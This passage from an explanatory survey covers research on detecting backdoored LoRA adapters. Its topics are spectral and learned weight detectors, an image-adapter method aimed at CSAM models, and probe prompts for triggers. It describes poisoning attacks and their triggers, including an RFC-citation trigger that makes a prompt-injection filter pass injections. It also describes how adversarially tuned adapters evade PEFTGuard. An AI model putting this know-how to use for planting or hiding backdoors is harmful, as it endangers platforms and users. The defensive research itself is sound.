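### Evidence for and against concentrated updates

The most direct evidence for the hypothesis comes from the tokens that the strongest direction promotes. For Llama adapters, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the leading output direction of one projection in layer 21 and listed the 20 tokens it promoted most. They recorded the position of the first token related to "HACKED", or 21 if the list had none. The average position was 21.0 for benign adapters, so no such token appeared. For poisoned adapters, it was 4.75 when 5% of the training examples were poisoned, 9.59 at 3% and 20.35 at 1%.

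Strong backdoors of this type seem to dominate the leading direction. Weak ones usually don't, at least not in a way that anyone can read from the tokens, so the detector must rely on subtler differences to find them.

Lelle found much less support for the hypothesis after comparing 30 poisoned adapters with 4 clean ones, all for the 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5. Measures of spectral concentration had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.64, barely better than chance. Lelle considers the hypothesis "decisively rejected," but that is too strong, because four clean adapters are very few and one entropy measure had an AUROC of 0.917, with lower entropy in the poisoned adapters, as the hypothesis predicts.

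The results may differ because the backdoors do. Ordinary training would never teach a model to write "HACKED", whereas Lelle's trigger makes the model choose "benign", a label it also uses for normal messages. The adapters may also differ in how much of the model they change. In the first version of their paper, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues say that their adapters "target layer 21." If training changed only that layer, the whole backdoor had to fit there, which would make it easier to detect. Lelle's adapters changed 196 matrices across 28 layers.

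Another possible reason is that Lelle's backdoor works mostly outside the attention projections. Each layer also has a feed-forward block, or MLP, which processes each token separately. Lelle ran a poisoned adapter on inputs with the trigger while replacing some of its internal outputs with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the output of the MLP's last matrix in four neighboring layers cut the trigger's success rate from 73.3% to as little as 3.3%. Replacing the output of the value projection never cut the rate below 46.7%. The experiment used only one poisoned adapter, but it suggests that a detector limited to attention projections could miss the most important part of some backdoors.

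Backdoors may be even harder to detect in larger models. With the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5, none of the 19 weight statistics Lelle tried reached an AUROC above 0.70, including the norm-based ones that had worked best on the smaller model. The random seed used in training affected the main norm statistic more than the poisoning did. Written summaries of the weight changes may not help either. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), Bulut found that a language model that read such summaries flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters.

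### PEFTGuard

In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to find by itself how backdoored adapters differ from harmless ones, rather than starting from a hypothesis about singular values. PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a group of methods that includes LoRA and several of its variants.

PEFTGuard computes the product BA for the query and value projections in every layer and stacks the resulting matrices. Adapters of different ranks have differently shaped A and B matrices, but the products always have the same shape for a given base model. For Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the stack contains 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or more than a billion numbers. A convolutional layer scans the stack for local patterns and condenses it. Further layers then classify the adapter as harmless or backdoored.

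Replacing the convolutional layer with one that only averages neighboring numbers reduced accuracy from 98.33% to 50%. Averaging evidently removes the pattern the network uses.

To train and test PEFTGuard, Sun and colleagues created PADBench, a collection of 13,300 harmless and backdoored adapters. For adapters that classify news stories or film reviews, they used four attacks with different triggers:

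- RIPPLES inserts a rare word such as "cf".
- InsertSent inserts a fixed sentence about watching a film with friends.
- Syntactic rewrites the text with a particular sentence structure.
- StyleBkd rewrites the text in a biblical style.

One backdoored news classifier labels any story containing the trigger as "World". Other adapters in the collection produce toxic answers when the input contains their trigger. Sun and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training examples for each backdoored adapter.

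PEFTGuard was at least 98% accurate for every combination of dataset and attack when its training and test adapters came from the same combination. In one experiment, it needed only 100 training adapters to reach 97% accuracy and 200 to reach 100%.

PEFTGuard's accuracy dropped sharply when it was tested on a different attack from the one it was trained on. Sun and colleagues trained it on each of the four attacks in turn and tested it on the other three, for 12 pairs in all. In six pairs its accuracy was exactly 50%, as it would be if the detector gave every adapter in a balanced test the same verdict. Accuracy exceeded 65% in only one pair, reaching 95.33% when the detector was trained on Syntactic and tested on StyleBkd.

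Part of the problem was the threshold. The detector trained on StyleBkd had an accuracy of 50% on Syntactic but an AUROC of 0.849, so it usually scored backdoored adapters above harmless ones. A better threshold would have raised its accuracy, but a service can't choose one for an attack it has never seen.

Training on several attacks worked much better. Sun and colleagues used contrastive learning, which trains the network to represent adapters with the same label similarly and those with different labels differently. They trained three classifiers on the same three attacks, averaged their weights and tested the averaged classifier on the fourth attack. Accuracy was between 90% and 95%, depending on which attack they left out.

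A detector trained on ordinary LoRA adapters was at least 99% accurate on the variants QLoRA, LoRA+ and DoRA, but it failed on AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank of each update during training. Its accuracy on AdaLoRA was 50% and its AUROC was 0. An AUROC of 0 means that the scores separated backdoored adapters from harmless ones completely but in reverse, with every backdoored adapter scoring below every harmless one.

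PEFTGuard also requires a new classifier for any base model whose matrices have different dimensions. Sun and colleagues describe an informal attempt to avoid this by shrinking the inputs to a common size. The method worked on the models they trained with, but they say its performance on unfamiliar models needs more study.

### Z-PEFT

In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) tried to make detection work better on unfamiliar attacks. They suspected that a network given a billion raw numbers would learn details of particular attacks and triggers, so they gave their detector only summaries of the singular values, though far more of them than Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues kept.

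An attention projection consists of several parts, called heads, that work in parallel. Llama-2-7B has 32 heads per layer. Z-PEFT takes the rows of B that belong to one head and multiplies them by A, which gives that head's share of the update. It does this for the query projection, the value projection and the sum of the two, and describes each result with 16 numbers. Eight of these are the largest singular values. The others are energy concentration, entropy, kurtosis, three measures of overall size and two measures of how many directions the update really uses:

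stable rank = (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / σ₁²

effective rank = eᴴ

For the singular values 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the stable rank is 65.5/64, or 1.02, and the effective rank is 2.03. The stable rank uses the squares of the singular values, so the small ones hardly affect it. Four equal singular values give 4 on both measures.

This adds up to 32 × 32 × 3 × 16 = 49,152 numbers per adapter, about 22,000 times fewer than PEFTGuard uses. A logistic regression then classifies the adapter. Because the input is smaller, the method needs much less compute. In one experiment, processing the training adapters and fitting the detector took 31 minutes, whereas PEFTGuard had completed almost three passes through the training data when it reached a 24-hour limit.

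Pitzalis and colleagues repeated the 12 tests in which a detector is trained on one attack and tested on another. Z-PEFT had an average AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.815 for PEFTGuard, and scored higher in 8 of the 12 tests. Its lowest AUROC was 0.601, when it was trained on Syntactic and tested on RIPPLES. PEFTGuard had reached 0.828 on the same pair in the tests by Sun and colleagues.

They also trained on three attacks and tested on the fourth. The table shows the AUROC for each attack left out of training. It includes the combined version of PEFTGuard from Sun and colleagues, which Pitzalis and colleagues did not use in their comparison, and the five-number detector from the first version of the paper by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues:

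| Attack left out | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard, 24-hour limit | PEFTGuard, combined | Five-number detector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| InsertSent | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.366 |
| RIPPLES | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.946 | 0.445 |
| Syntactic | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.993 | 0.460 |
| StyleBkd | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.989 | 0.602 |

Z-PEFT clearly beat the PEFTGuard version trained for 24 hours. The combined PEFTGuard version did slightly better than Z-PEFT on average, although the figures come from separate experiments and may not be exactly comparable. Z-PEFT's main advantage may therefore be that it needs less compute, which matters to a service that has to recalibrate for many base models.

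The five-number detector did no better than chance on average, despite 97% accuracy in its own test. It examines only layer 21, which its designers had chosen for a different Llama model, and adds the projections together. The later 20-number detector keeps them separate but still examines only one layer. Pitzalis and colleagues did not test it and could not have computed all 20 numbers, because PADBench provides only the query and value projections.

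### Where Z-PEFT fails

Pitzalis and colleagues also trained Z-PEFT on a mixture of datasets, attacks, LoRA variants and ranks from 8 to 2,048, to imitate a real service. Its AUROC was 0.999 on new adapters from the same mixture. One of the attacks, called Alpaca, uses a single odd word as a trigger to make the model give toxic answers. The detector separated Alpaca's harmless and backdoored adapters perfectly when the training set included examples of Alpaca, but its AUROC on that attack was 0.635 when they left Alpaca out.

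Adding variety to the training set sometimes made detection worse. On rank-256 adapters from another attack, which also produces toxic answers, Z-PEFT had an AUROC of 0.9999 after training only on adapters of other ranks from the same attack, but 0.887 after training on the whole mixture without those rank-256 adapters. A detector that covers many situations may lose some accuracy on each.

AdaLoRA was a problem for Z-PEFT as well. The AUROC was at least 0.99 when the researchers left out any one of the other four fine-tuning methods, but it fell to 0.263 for AdaLoRA. An AUROC this far below 0.5 again means the scores were mostly in reverse order. Reversing them would help with AdaLoRA, but a service would need labeled AdaLoRA adapters to know that, and it could then train on those instead. The configuration file normally names the fine-tuning method, so a service could at least avoid scoring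 types of adapter that its detector was not trained on.

The accuracy figures for Z-PEFT are less useful than its AUROCs. Pitzalis and colleagues set the threshold using the number of backdoored adapters in the test set. If 50 of 100 test adapters had a backdoor, for example, they flagged the 50 with the highest scores. They acknowledge that this measures how well the scores separate backdoored adapters from clean ones, and that a real service would have to set its threshold another way. A service does not know how many of its uploads contain backdoors, and PEFTGuard's results show how much a poor threshold can worsen detection.

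It is also unclear whether Z-PEFT's success supports the original hypothesis. The most influential features were mostly concentration, entropy, kurtosis and the rank measures, while measures of size generally mattered less, which is roughly the opposite of what Lelle found. But a logistic regression can use a difference in either direction, and Z-PEFT looks at each head separately. Its results therefore show that backdoors change the pattern of singular values in PADBench adapters, but not that they concentrate the whole update in a few directions.

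Neither spectral detector uses the singular vectors, which can reveal what an adapter is about, as in Africa and colleagues' work on image adapters. The detectors can flag an adapter as unusual, but they do not identify the trigger or the response. Someone would still have to investigate whether a flagged adapter is harmful. None of the three teams tested adapters that openly remove a model's safeguards without a trigger, so a low score is not evidence that the model will still refuse harmful requests with the adapter applied.

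### Attackers who know the detector

Anyone can study a published detector and adjust an adapter to avoid it. Sun and colleagues tested this on PEFTGuard with film-review adapters. They assumed an attacker who trains a copy of the detector on the same data and uses it to find small weight changes that lower the adapter's score.

Random changes never got an adapter past PEFTGuard, but optimized ones did. In one test, 65% of the altered adapters went undetected. The trigger still worked 79% of the time on average, and accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at 97.1%. With larger changes, all the adapters went undetected and accuracy was still 96.9%, but the trigger's average success rate fell to 45.5%.

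In these two tests, evading PEFTGuard did no real damage to the adapter beyond making the trigger less reliable. Sun and colleagues' conclusion that evasion significantly damages the adapter holds for the attacks that changed the weights most crudely. The trigger's reliability also varied widely between adapters. The average was 45.5% with a standard deviation of 48 percentage points, close to the maximum possible for that average, so the trigger must have worked almost every time in some adapters and hardly ever in others. An attacker could test several altered adapters and upload one whose trigger still works.

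Neither Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues nor Pitzalis and colleagues tested against an adaptive attacker. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues acknowledge that someone could train an adapter to spread the backdoor over more directions or projections. They expect this to make the backdoor less effective, but they did not measure by how much.

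## Identifying what an adapter was trained on from its weights

Spectral backdoor detectors such as Z-PEFT use an update's singular values but not its singular vectors. In July 2026, Africa and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published a method that uses the vectors to work out what an image adapter learned to generate. They aim to find, without generating any images, adapters that produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

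In tests on harmless adapters, the method very accurately identified whether the faces in the training images belonged to children or adults. The tests included no harmful adapters, so the method's detection rate for real CSAM adapters is unknown.

### Why testers cannot simply generate images

Testing a suspected adapter by generating a picture would produce CSAM if the suspicion were correct. In the UK, making, possessing or distributing such images is a crime even if they are AI-generated (Home Office factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, May 2026). In a November 2025 House of Lords debate, peers heard that testers could be prosecuted for illegal images they create while testing (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Hanson (2025) writes in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that AI companies therefore cannot tell when a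 safeguard fails or whether a fix works.

Even if testing were legal, someone might have to look at the images, which might depict real victims. The factsheet mentions a webpage with links to models that imitated 128 named victims of abuse. Testing can also miss an adapter whose subject appears only with a secret trigger.

The adapters have a different legal status from the images. According to the factsheet, models fine-tuned to produce CSAM were still legal in the UK on May 11, 2026. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will make it an offence in England and Wales to make, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. Other sections do the same for Scotland and Northern Ireland. The definition includes programs and "information in electronic form", which seems broad enough to cover an adapter file. As of August 25, 2026, the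 official text marked these sections as not yet in force.

The new offence has exceptions for people who handle a generator to prevent, detect or investigate crime, for the intelligence agencies, and for the communications regulator, Ofcom. An internet service that stores a generator for a user commits no offence if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out. These exceptions apply to the generator, while any images a test creates come under older laws with their own rules.

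Since June 29, 2026, section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has allowed ministers to make regulations creating legal defences for people they authorize to test technology. Testers can investigate whether something, such as a suspicious adapter, was made to produce illegal material, or whether an ordinary product could be used to produce it. A government press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, gives AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as examples of possible testers.

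The power in section 111 protects a tester only once ministers have made the regulations and then authorized that tester. Until then, a hub's moderators could not rely on it to generate test images. Ministers can also impose conditions on the authorization or withdraw it later. A method that only reads the adapter file avoids this problem because it generates no images.

### Using the strongest output direction

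The image generators in the study start from random noise and remove it in steps, using cross-attention layers to bring in information from the text prompt at each step. For each cross-attention matrix it uses, the method computes the leading left singular vector of the adapter's update, which is the output direction that the update stretches most. It then joins the vectors from all the layers into one long vector, called u₁.

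For Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open-weight image generator, u₁ covers 16 matrices and contains 12,480 numbers. A simple classifier, usually a logistic regression, learns from labeled adapters to predict an adapter's subject from its u₁. All of this runs on an ordinary CPU without loading the base model.

The choice of vector rests on the idealized adapter that adds one direction, w, in response to one cue, a. Given an input x:

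ΔW = γwaᵀ, so ΔWx = γ(aᵀx)w.

The number aᵀx measures how strongly the input contains the cue. Like γ, it affects how much the adapter adds but not the direction.

For example, let w = (3, 4), a = (1, 2) and γ = 2. The update then has columns (6, 8) and (12, 16). Both are multiples of (3, 4), so the leading left singular vector is (3, 4) scaled to length 1, or (0.6, 0.8). Halving γ halves every entry without changing this vector. Changing the cue a to (5, −1), with γ = 2, gives the columns (30, 40) and (−6, −8), which are still multiples of (3, 4).

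An uploader who rescales the adapter changes γ, and one who trains it with a different trigger word changes a. Neither change affects w in this model. The uploader cannot freely change w, because it carries the subject that the adapter is supposed to draw. (Reversing the sign of a singular vector leaves it equally valid, so the method matches signs before comparing adapters.)

The way LoRA training begins, with B at zero and random numbers A₀ in A, also favors the output side. Suppose the training signal for the whole matrix is waᵀ. After one step of size η, the update is

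ΔW = −ηw(A₀ᵀA₀a)ᵀ.

The random numbers have distorted the cue, which is now A₀ᵀA₀a, but the output direction is still w. This argument covers only the first step, and later steps change both A and B, but the experimental results are consistent with it. On a test with seven kinds of subject, the left vectors had an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.822 for the right vectors, which represent the cue. Using both did not improve on the left vectors alone, with an AUROC of 0.977.

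A real adapter learns more than one thing, so its strongest direction is only an approximation of w. How stable that direction is depends on the gap, g, between the two largest singular values. If something changes the update by an amount ε, measured by the largest singular value of the change, and ε is smaller than g, the leading direction turns by an angle θ that satisfies

sin θ ≤ ε / (g − ε).

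With singular values of 8 and 3, the gap is 5, so a change of size 1 turns the first direction by at most about 14 degrees. If the values are 4 and 3.5, the gap is 0.5, and the same change could make the second value larger than the first. The method should therefore work best on adapters with one dominant subject.

### Learning from harmless adapters

A classifier needs labeled examples, but the researchers could not train CSAM adapters to provide them. They instead used proxy supervision, training a detector on a related property that is legal and ethical to study. Their proxy was the apparent age of the people in the training images. They trained 300 adapters on non-sexual, synthetic images of the faces of adults, youths or children.

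The dataset also includes 657 adapters on other subjects, for a total of 957 in seven categories, all for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each adapter was trained on one subject. The rank, learning rate and optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) varied at random across adapters, so that the classifier could not rely on fixed training settings.

To score the classifier, Africa and colleagues calculated how well it separated each category from the other six, always on adapters held back from training. The average AUROC was 0.976:

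| Category | Adapters | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Faces of different ages | 300 | 0.998 |
| Animal genera | 300 | 0.984 |
| Birds | 100 | 0.945 |
| Scenes | 100 | 0.963 |
| Objects | 100 | 0.989 |
| Textures | 47 | 0.951 |
| Land cover | 10 | 1.000 |

The 0.998 in the first row means that the classifier could tell face adapters from the rest, but it doesn't show whether the classifier could tell a child from an adult. The perfect score for land cover is based on only ten adapters. When the classifier had to choose one category for each adapter, its accuracy averaged 76.1% across the categories. The AUROCs are higher because an adapter only has to score above those from other categories.

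Several controls suggest that the signal is real. The AUROC fell to 0.500 when the researchers shuffled the labels and to 0.506 when they replaced u₁ with random numbers. The same vectors did not predict the training settings, with AUROCs of 0.51 for rank, 0.55 for learning rate and 0.43 for the optimizer. Putting random captions on the training images did not change how well the classifier recognized subjects.

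These controls do not rule out that the classifier partly recognized datasets. Each category came from its own collection of images, and collections differ in resolution, framing and quality. One of the animal genera was a group of woodpeckers, so separating woodpeckers in one collection from birds in another counted as correct.

Africa and colleagues used the woodpeckers to check for this problem. They trained a bird detector on one of the two collections and tested whether it recognized birds from the other. Its AUROC was 0.77 in one direction and 0.85 in the other, compared with 0.957 when the training data included both. The detector learned something about birds, but it was much less reliable on images from a new source. Part of the drop may be because woodpeckers are not typical of all birds.

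### Telling children from adults

The age test avoids the dataset problem because all its faces came from one collection. A classifier distinguished adapters trained on adults, youths and children with an average AUROC of 0.993, which is the most relevant result for child safety. But the researchers did not train the classifier on adapters from one collection of faces and test it on adapters from another, as they did with birds. Its performance on adapters made from ordinary photographs could be noticeably worse.

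The method also worked on two newer image generators, SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell. Their layers differ in number and size, so each base model needed its own detector. The table includes each model family's share of the adapters in the researchers' survey of a hosting platform:

| Base model | Seven categories | Age | Animal genera | Family's share of platform |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.976 | 0.993 | 0.987 | 4.0% |
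| SDXL | 0.997 | 0.987 | 0.940 | 18.5% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.998 | 68.7% |

The AUROC for age was high on all three models. However, the tests with hidden subjects, mixed subjects and deliberate weight changes used only Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has the smallest share of adapters. A hub would want these tests repeated on FLUX, the family most of its adapters are built on.

Building a detector for another base model may not take many training adapters. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, three training adapters per category gave an AUROC of about 0.87, and 80 per category gave about 0.97. A hub would still have to train those adapters and check the detector every time a new base model became popular.

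The current detector examines cross-attention updates, but about a fifth of the adapters in the survey changed only feed-forward or projection layers and so have none. In a small test with 120 adapters and four categories, vectors from those other layers worked just as well as vectors from cross-attention, so a separate version of the detector could probably cover these adapters. The method is untested on the text encoder, the part of an image generator that processes the prompt, and the current version would miss an adapter that changes only the text encoder.

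The singular values also contain information about the subject. The eight largest from each layer, just 128 numbers in total, distinguished the seven categories with an AUROC of 0.959. This is a reason for caution with spectral backdoor detectors, since an unusual set of singular values may reflect an adapter's subject rather than a backdoor.

### Adapters that have nothing to do with age

Most adapters on a hub have nothing to do with a person's age, but a three-way classifier still has to divide its probability between child, youth and adult, even for an adapter that generates wallpaper. Ideally, it would give each class about a third, and the hub would ignore any result where no class is clearly the most likely.

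The age detector gave no confident answers on 627 adapters trained on unrelated content. Its highest probability for each adapter averaged 0.367, close to the minimum possible value of 0.333, and never exceeded the 0.7 threshold for a confident answer. With no errors in 627 cases, the error rate is at most about 0.5% at 95% confidence. A detector for SDXL also made no confident errors on 627 unrelated adapters.

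Africa and colleagues also tested 100 harmless adapters trained on people, without age labels. The detector again made no confident classification, and its highest probability averaged 0.40. They take this to mean that it responds to age and not to faces in general. But people have an age whether or not anyone labels it, so if an adapter showed one adult, a good age detector should have classified it as "adult" with some confidence. Its failure to do so could also mean that it works poorly on people from outside its training collection, in which case it might miss children too.

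A low false positive rate is only useful if the detector still flags the adapters it should. The researchers describe the detector as confident on the age adapters, but they do not report what share of the child adapters scored above 0.7. That share cannot be determined from the AUROC of 0.993, which does not depend on any threshold.

The study also tested whether a hub could screen without labels by looking for unusual adapters. This worked for textures (AUROC 0.96) and scenes (0.92), but for the age adapters it was no better than chance (0.49). Face adapters evidently do not stand out, so a detector has to learn from labeled examples.

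### Mixed and hidden subjects

An adapter's training images may show both children and adults. Africa and colleagues trained 270 adapters on such mixtures, with children in 10% to 90% of the images, and applied the detector that had learned only from adapters trained on unmixed images. The probability it gave to "child" rose steadily with the share of images showing children, with a rank correlation of 0.94. A correlation of 1 would mean that a larger share always went with a higher probability.

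The probability passed the midpoint only when about 55% of the images showed children. A hub that flagged adapters above the midpoint would therefore tend to miss one trained on 30% child images and 70% adult images.

A related experiment added images of faces to the training data of adapters for unrelated subjects. The AUROC for separating these adapters from ones trained without faces was between 0.80 and 0.88 when faces made up 5% to 10% of the images, and 1.00 when they made up half. A small part of the training data can thus leave a detectable trace, although the classifier only had to detect faces, not their age.

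To hide the subject, the researchers also trained 60 adapters to learn apparent age only in combination with a rare trigger word, and added ordinary images so that the adapters would look harmless without it. Another 60 learned age without a trigger. The AUROC for the three age groups was 1.00 for the adapters without a trigger and 0.83 for those with one. Among those with a trigger, it was 0.96 for children but 0.68 for youths.

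Africa and colleagues compare the 0.83 with a "chance floor" of 0.33, the accuracy of guessing among three equally common groups, but the chance level for an AUROC is 0.5. The result for children is still impressive, though it comes from only 60 adapters divided among three groups. The drop from 1.00 also shows that a trigger affects the leading direction in practice, whereas in the one-direction model it does not.

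The vectors perfectly separated the 60 hidden adapters from the 60 open ones. However, the hidden adapters had ordinary images added to their training data, and the classifier may have detected the effect of those images. The result therefore does not show that the method can detect backdoors in general.

Simple changes to the weights barely affected the age detector. Its AUROC was 0.992 on the unmodified weights, 0.985 after the researchers added random noise on the same scale as the weights, and 0.971 with twice as much noise. Storing the weights with 4 bits per number gave 0.990. Rescaling had no effect, as the mathematics guarantees. Two other evasion techniques were "moderately effective", so an adaptive attacker could sometimes get past the detector. The researchers withheld the details of these techniques to avoid helping offenders.

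### From a child subject to abusive content

Adapters that draw children are usually harmless. Parents use them to make family portraits, and illustrators use them to keep a child character consistent throughout a picture book. A detector trained only to detect age would flag these adapters along with abusive ones. Calling these flags false positives is slightly misleading, because the detector would have identified the subject correctly. But a moderator also needs to know whether the adapter produces sexual images, and this detector cannot determine that.

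The detector also might not classify a CSAM adapter as a child adapter. The list u₁ keeps only the strongest change that the adapter makes to each matrix. If the base model can already draw children but not explicit scenes, that change might concern the explicit content. The detector usually gives no confident answer on unfamiliar content like this, which keeps false alarms low but could also cause it to miss the adapters it is meant to find.

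The mixture experiment is the best evidence that the detector can handle cases between its training examples. But those adapters varied only in the share of child images, and none combined age with a second property such as nudity. Africa and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not guarantee that the detector will work on adapters that combine children with sexual content. They add that real adapters may contain several subjects or be fine-tuned repeatedly, while each of their main training adapters had one subject.

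Keeping the second and third singular vectors might help with adapters trained on several subjects. It raised the AUROC on the seven categories only from 0.979 to 0.985, but each of those adapters had a single subject, so there was little to gain. A hub could also use a second detector, trained on adapters for lawful adult pornography, and give priority to adapters that both detectors flag. Nobody knows how well this would work, because Africa and colleagues did not train any sexual adapters.

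Requiring both signals would also let some dangerous files through. According to the Home Office factsheet, offenders train models on abuse images or on the likeness of a specific child. A model of a child's likeness could be trained on ordinary photographs, and the weights might look just like those of a family-portrait adapter. The difference would be the maker's intent, which no analysis of the weights can establish.

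### A layer of moderation

Africa and colleagues propose their method as one layer of moderation, alongside metadata review and perceptual hashing, which compares images with a database of known abuse images. Each covers a weakness in the others. Perceptual hashing works well on images already in the database but cannot recognize newly generated ones. Weight analysis needs neither an honest description nor an image, so it could also work on files found outside a hub, which may have no description.

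The researchers suggest using the detector's confidence to decide which adapters people should review first. That seems better than automatic removal, because many innocent adapters depict children. A reviewer could consider a high "child" score together with the title, the uploader's other files and the base model, without seeing an abusive image.

The method could be combined with Gaussian probing, which runs the image generator on random noise and examines its activations without producing a finished picture. Africa and colleagues found that the two methods make partly different mistakes.

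A hub would also need a plan for acting on flags. Once the new UK offence is in force, services that store users' files will be protected only if they remove a generator promptly after learning that it is one. A score from an unproven detector probably does not count as knowing, but ignoring a series of high scores would be hard to defend. The hub might therefore remove or report flagged adapters that it cannot lawfully test, including some that are not generators.

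The most useful next experiment would be to run the detector on confirmed CSAM adapters. Africa and colleagues hope that law enforcement and child-safety teams will evaluate the method in more realistic settings. A police force that already holds such adapters as evidence could compute u₁ from the files and measure the detection rate without generating any images.

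## Testing a finished adapter by running it

The most direct way to find out what an adapter does is to run it with its base model and look at the answers. Anyone who has both can do this, without the training data that guides auditing agents or the labeled adapters that spectral detectors learn from. However, a test reveals a backdoor only if an input comes close enough to the trigger.

In one 2026 study, test phrases that shared a word with the trigger exposed all 30 backdoored adapters. In another study from that year, a language model compared the outputs of adapters with those of their base model on six ordinary tasks. It flagged 41 of 48 backdoored adapters, although none of the tasks contained the trigger.

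### What an ordinary test can find

Missing safeguards are relatively easy to detect. Like an auditing agent, a screener can send harmful requests to the base model with and without the adapter and compare how often the model complies.

Backdoors are harder to find because the adapter behaves normally without its trigger, as Lelle's adapters for spotting prompt injections did.

A model that learns to respond to one phrase often responds to similar phrases too, which helps testers. Which phrases count as similar depends on the model and the trigger.

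### Which phrases set off a backdoor

Lelle's trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which cites one of a numbered series of technical documents about the internet. Lelle expected any technical authority followed by a section number to trigger the adapter. To test this, Lelle put 42 phrases of ten kinds in front of prompt injections and counted how often the adapter labeled the injection benign.

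The table shows some of the results for adapters trained with 25 poisoned examples. The Llama column gives the range for two adapters and leaves out a third, which learned the trigger poorly.

| Text in front of the injection | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---:|---:|
| The trigger itself | 100% | 90–97% |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 92% | 21–26% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 81% | 22–27% |
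| Other technical standards with a section number | 20% | 43–48% |
| Section numbers alone | 3% | 23–27% |
| Legal and regulatory citations | 3% | 45–48% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 19–22% |

On Qwen, the trigger's effect came almost entirely from "RFC". Leaving out the section number made little difference, while citations of other standards usually failed to activate the backdoor even when they had exactly the same structure. Lelle calls this token-level generalization, meaning that the backdoor responds to inputs that share particular tokens with the trigger, but not to inputs that share only its structure.

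Llama was trained on the same data, but its backdoor responded mainly to "per", the first word of the trigger. Phrases that began with those three letters activated it 84% to 90% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for all other phrases. Even "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which Lelle included as a meaningless control, worked 85% to 90% of the time. Llama splits "perfunctory" into pieces, the first of which is the same token as "per". The trigger in capital letters worked only 5% to 8% of the time.

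Lelle cannot explain why one model chose a rare token and the other a common one. A tester therefore cannot assume that phrases chosen for one base model will work on another, even if an attacker uses the same trigger for both.

### Detecting backdoors with probe prompts

A probe prompt is a test input designed to set off hidden behavior. Lelle's detector makes its probe prompts by putting each of about 20 phrases in front of the injections in a test set. For each phrase, it calculates r, the share of injections that the adapter labels benign. It then computes two numbers from the m phrases:

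mean attack rate = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) / m

outlier gap = largest r − mean attack rate

Suppose one of 20 phrases works on 40% of the injections and the rest never work. The mean attack rate is only 0.02, but the outlier gap is 0.38, so the gap exposes a narrow backdoor better than the mean does. A backdoor that responded equally to every phrase would have a gap of zero, but its mean attack rate would reveal it.

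Lelle calibrated the detector on 4 clean adapters and 30 poisoned ones, using the highest clean score as the threshold. The poisoned adapters had 15 to 24 poisoned training examples each, and their triggers worked between about 31% and 94% of the time on average. With a set of 21 phrases that included the trigger, the detector caught all 30 poisoned adapters. It also caught all 30 when the set left out the trigger, as long as it included five other RFC citations.

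Without any RFC citations, the outlier gap caught 25 of the 30 and the mean attack rate caught 26. Every adapter that either measure missed was trained on fewer than 20 poisoned examples, so its trigger was unreliable. Those misses are less serious but can still do harm, because an attacker whose trigger works on a third of messages can send several. The detector did this well partly because citations of other standards occasionally triggered the stronger backdoors.

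The false positive rate is much less certain. None of the four clean adapters raised a false alarm, but with so small a sample the true rate could be as high as 53% at 95% confidence, and Lelle had chosen the threshold to fit those same four. The threshold for the outlier gap was also small, at 0.025. The test set had 60 injections, so a phrase that changed the label on just two of them could be enough to flag an adapter.

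The detector also works only if the tester knows what a bad answer looks like. Someone who attacks an injection filter obviously wants it to answer "benign". But someone who adds a backdoor to a general chatbot could want almost any response, so the tester would have to guess the harmful response as well as the trigger.

### Why the behavioral threshold transferred

Lelle also built a detector that uses only the weights. For each of an adapter's 196 update matrices, it divides the Frobenius norm by the square root of the number of entries, which gives the typical size of an entry. It then calculates the standard deviation of these 196 sizes. On the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, every poisoned adapter had a higher standard deviation than every clean one, for an AUROC of 1.000. The detector also caught the adapters that the probe prompts had missed, and it took less than a second per adapter.

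Its AUROC fell to 0.645 on the 7-billion-weight Qwen model. The poisoning shifted the statistic by about four times the normal variation between clean adapters on the smaller model, but by only a quarter of that variation on the larger one. A new threshold would not have fixed this, because the clean and poisoned values overlapped almost completely.

The standard deviation of the updates also failed on Llama, with an AUROC of 0.556. Their average size did separate three poisoned Llama adapters from three clean ones, but this could be chance. A statistic unrelated to poisoning would rank all three poisoned adapters highest one time in 20, and Lelle had many statistics to choose from.

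Even on the original model, the right threshold depended on the adapter's rank. The threshold chosen for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A screener can read the rank from the configuration file, but would need a separate threshold for each rank.

The behavioral detector worked on the other two models with its original threshold. On the larger Qwen model, the outlier gap was 0.016 for a clean adapter and between 0.38 and 0.85 for six poisoned ones. On Llama, it was 0.012 for a clean adapter and between 0.17 and 0.60 for three poisoned ones.

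The likely reason is that the outlier gap has the same meaning for every model. It measures how much a phrase changes the labels, and on a clean adapter an irrelevant phrase should change very few. The size of a weight update has no such baseline, because it varies with the base model, the rank and the random initialization. A backdoor may add little to that variation.

However, each of these transfer tests had only one clean adapter. When Lelle later used a larger set of phrases on the original model, a clean adapter had an outlier gap of 0.031, above the 0.025 threshold, so the detector would have raised a false alarm. The results are good evidence that adapters with strong backdoors score far higher than clean ones on all three models, but not that 0.025 is the right threshold.

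### When no probe comes close to the trigger

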